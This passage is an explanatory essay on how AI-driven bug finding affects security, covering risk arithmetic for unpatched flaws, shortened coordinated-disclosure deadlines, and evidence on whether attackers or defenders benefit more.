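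Finding a flaw can temporarily increase the danger, because the published fix reveals the flaw to attackers. Suppose an attacker has a 0.2% chance each month of breaking into a system through an unreported flaw, and a 2% chance each month once a fix is public but not installed. An owner who takes four months to install the fix faces a risk of about 8% in that time, the same as over 40 months with the flaw unreported. If the owner takes a week, the risk is about 0.5%, the same as over two and a half months. Finding the flaw is therefore worthwhile for an owner who installs the fix quickly, but may not be for one who is slow.

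Keeping quiet becomes less attractive as attackers get better at finding flaws themselves. If the 0.2% in the example rises to 1%, the slow owner's 8% corresponds to only eight months. Anthropic makes a similar argument in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The company used to give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw because it assumed nobody else would find it in the meantime. It now sees others rediscovering flaws more often, and from January 2027 it will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. A shorter deadline may make maintainers work faster, but if they miss it, attackers get a description of an unfixed flaw. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

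### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The best evidence that attackers benefit more is that exploiting a flaw takes days, while installing a fix takes months. Google's discovery of exploit_agent, which wrote exploits from published fixes, shows how models can help attackers use that gap. Attackers may not even have to wait for a fix to be released, because open-source programmers often discuss and repair flaws in public. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn such clues into working exploits. He concludes that projects need to release fixes faster.

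Firefox's example shows that a software maker with enough resources can remove hundreds of flaws at once, and other makers are speeding up. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, has moved to updates every two weeks because AI is finding so many bugs, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). Recorded attacks also give optimists some support. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it linked to Anthropic's work, and Rapid7 saw AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked.

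AI use often goes unrecognized, so the true share is probably above 8%. Attackers may have exploited only two of the flaws because fixes arrived in time, or because the other 440 were never much use to them. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) found in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* that real attacks concentrate on a small subset of published flaws, so a low rate of exploitation is normal. To credit the program with preventing attacks, researchers would need to compare these flaws with similar ones that defenders found without AI.

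The balance between protection and danger probably differs between kinds of software. Most people's browsers update themselves, so Mozilla can fix a flaw on millions of computers within days. A factory may have to stop production to update a controller, and a small company may have nobody responsible for installing fixes. Moody's analysts warn that smaller companies could become worthwhile targets as AI makes attacks cheaper. A model that finds another thousand flaws may endanger these companies more than it protects them until they install the fixes.
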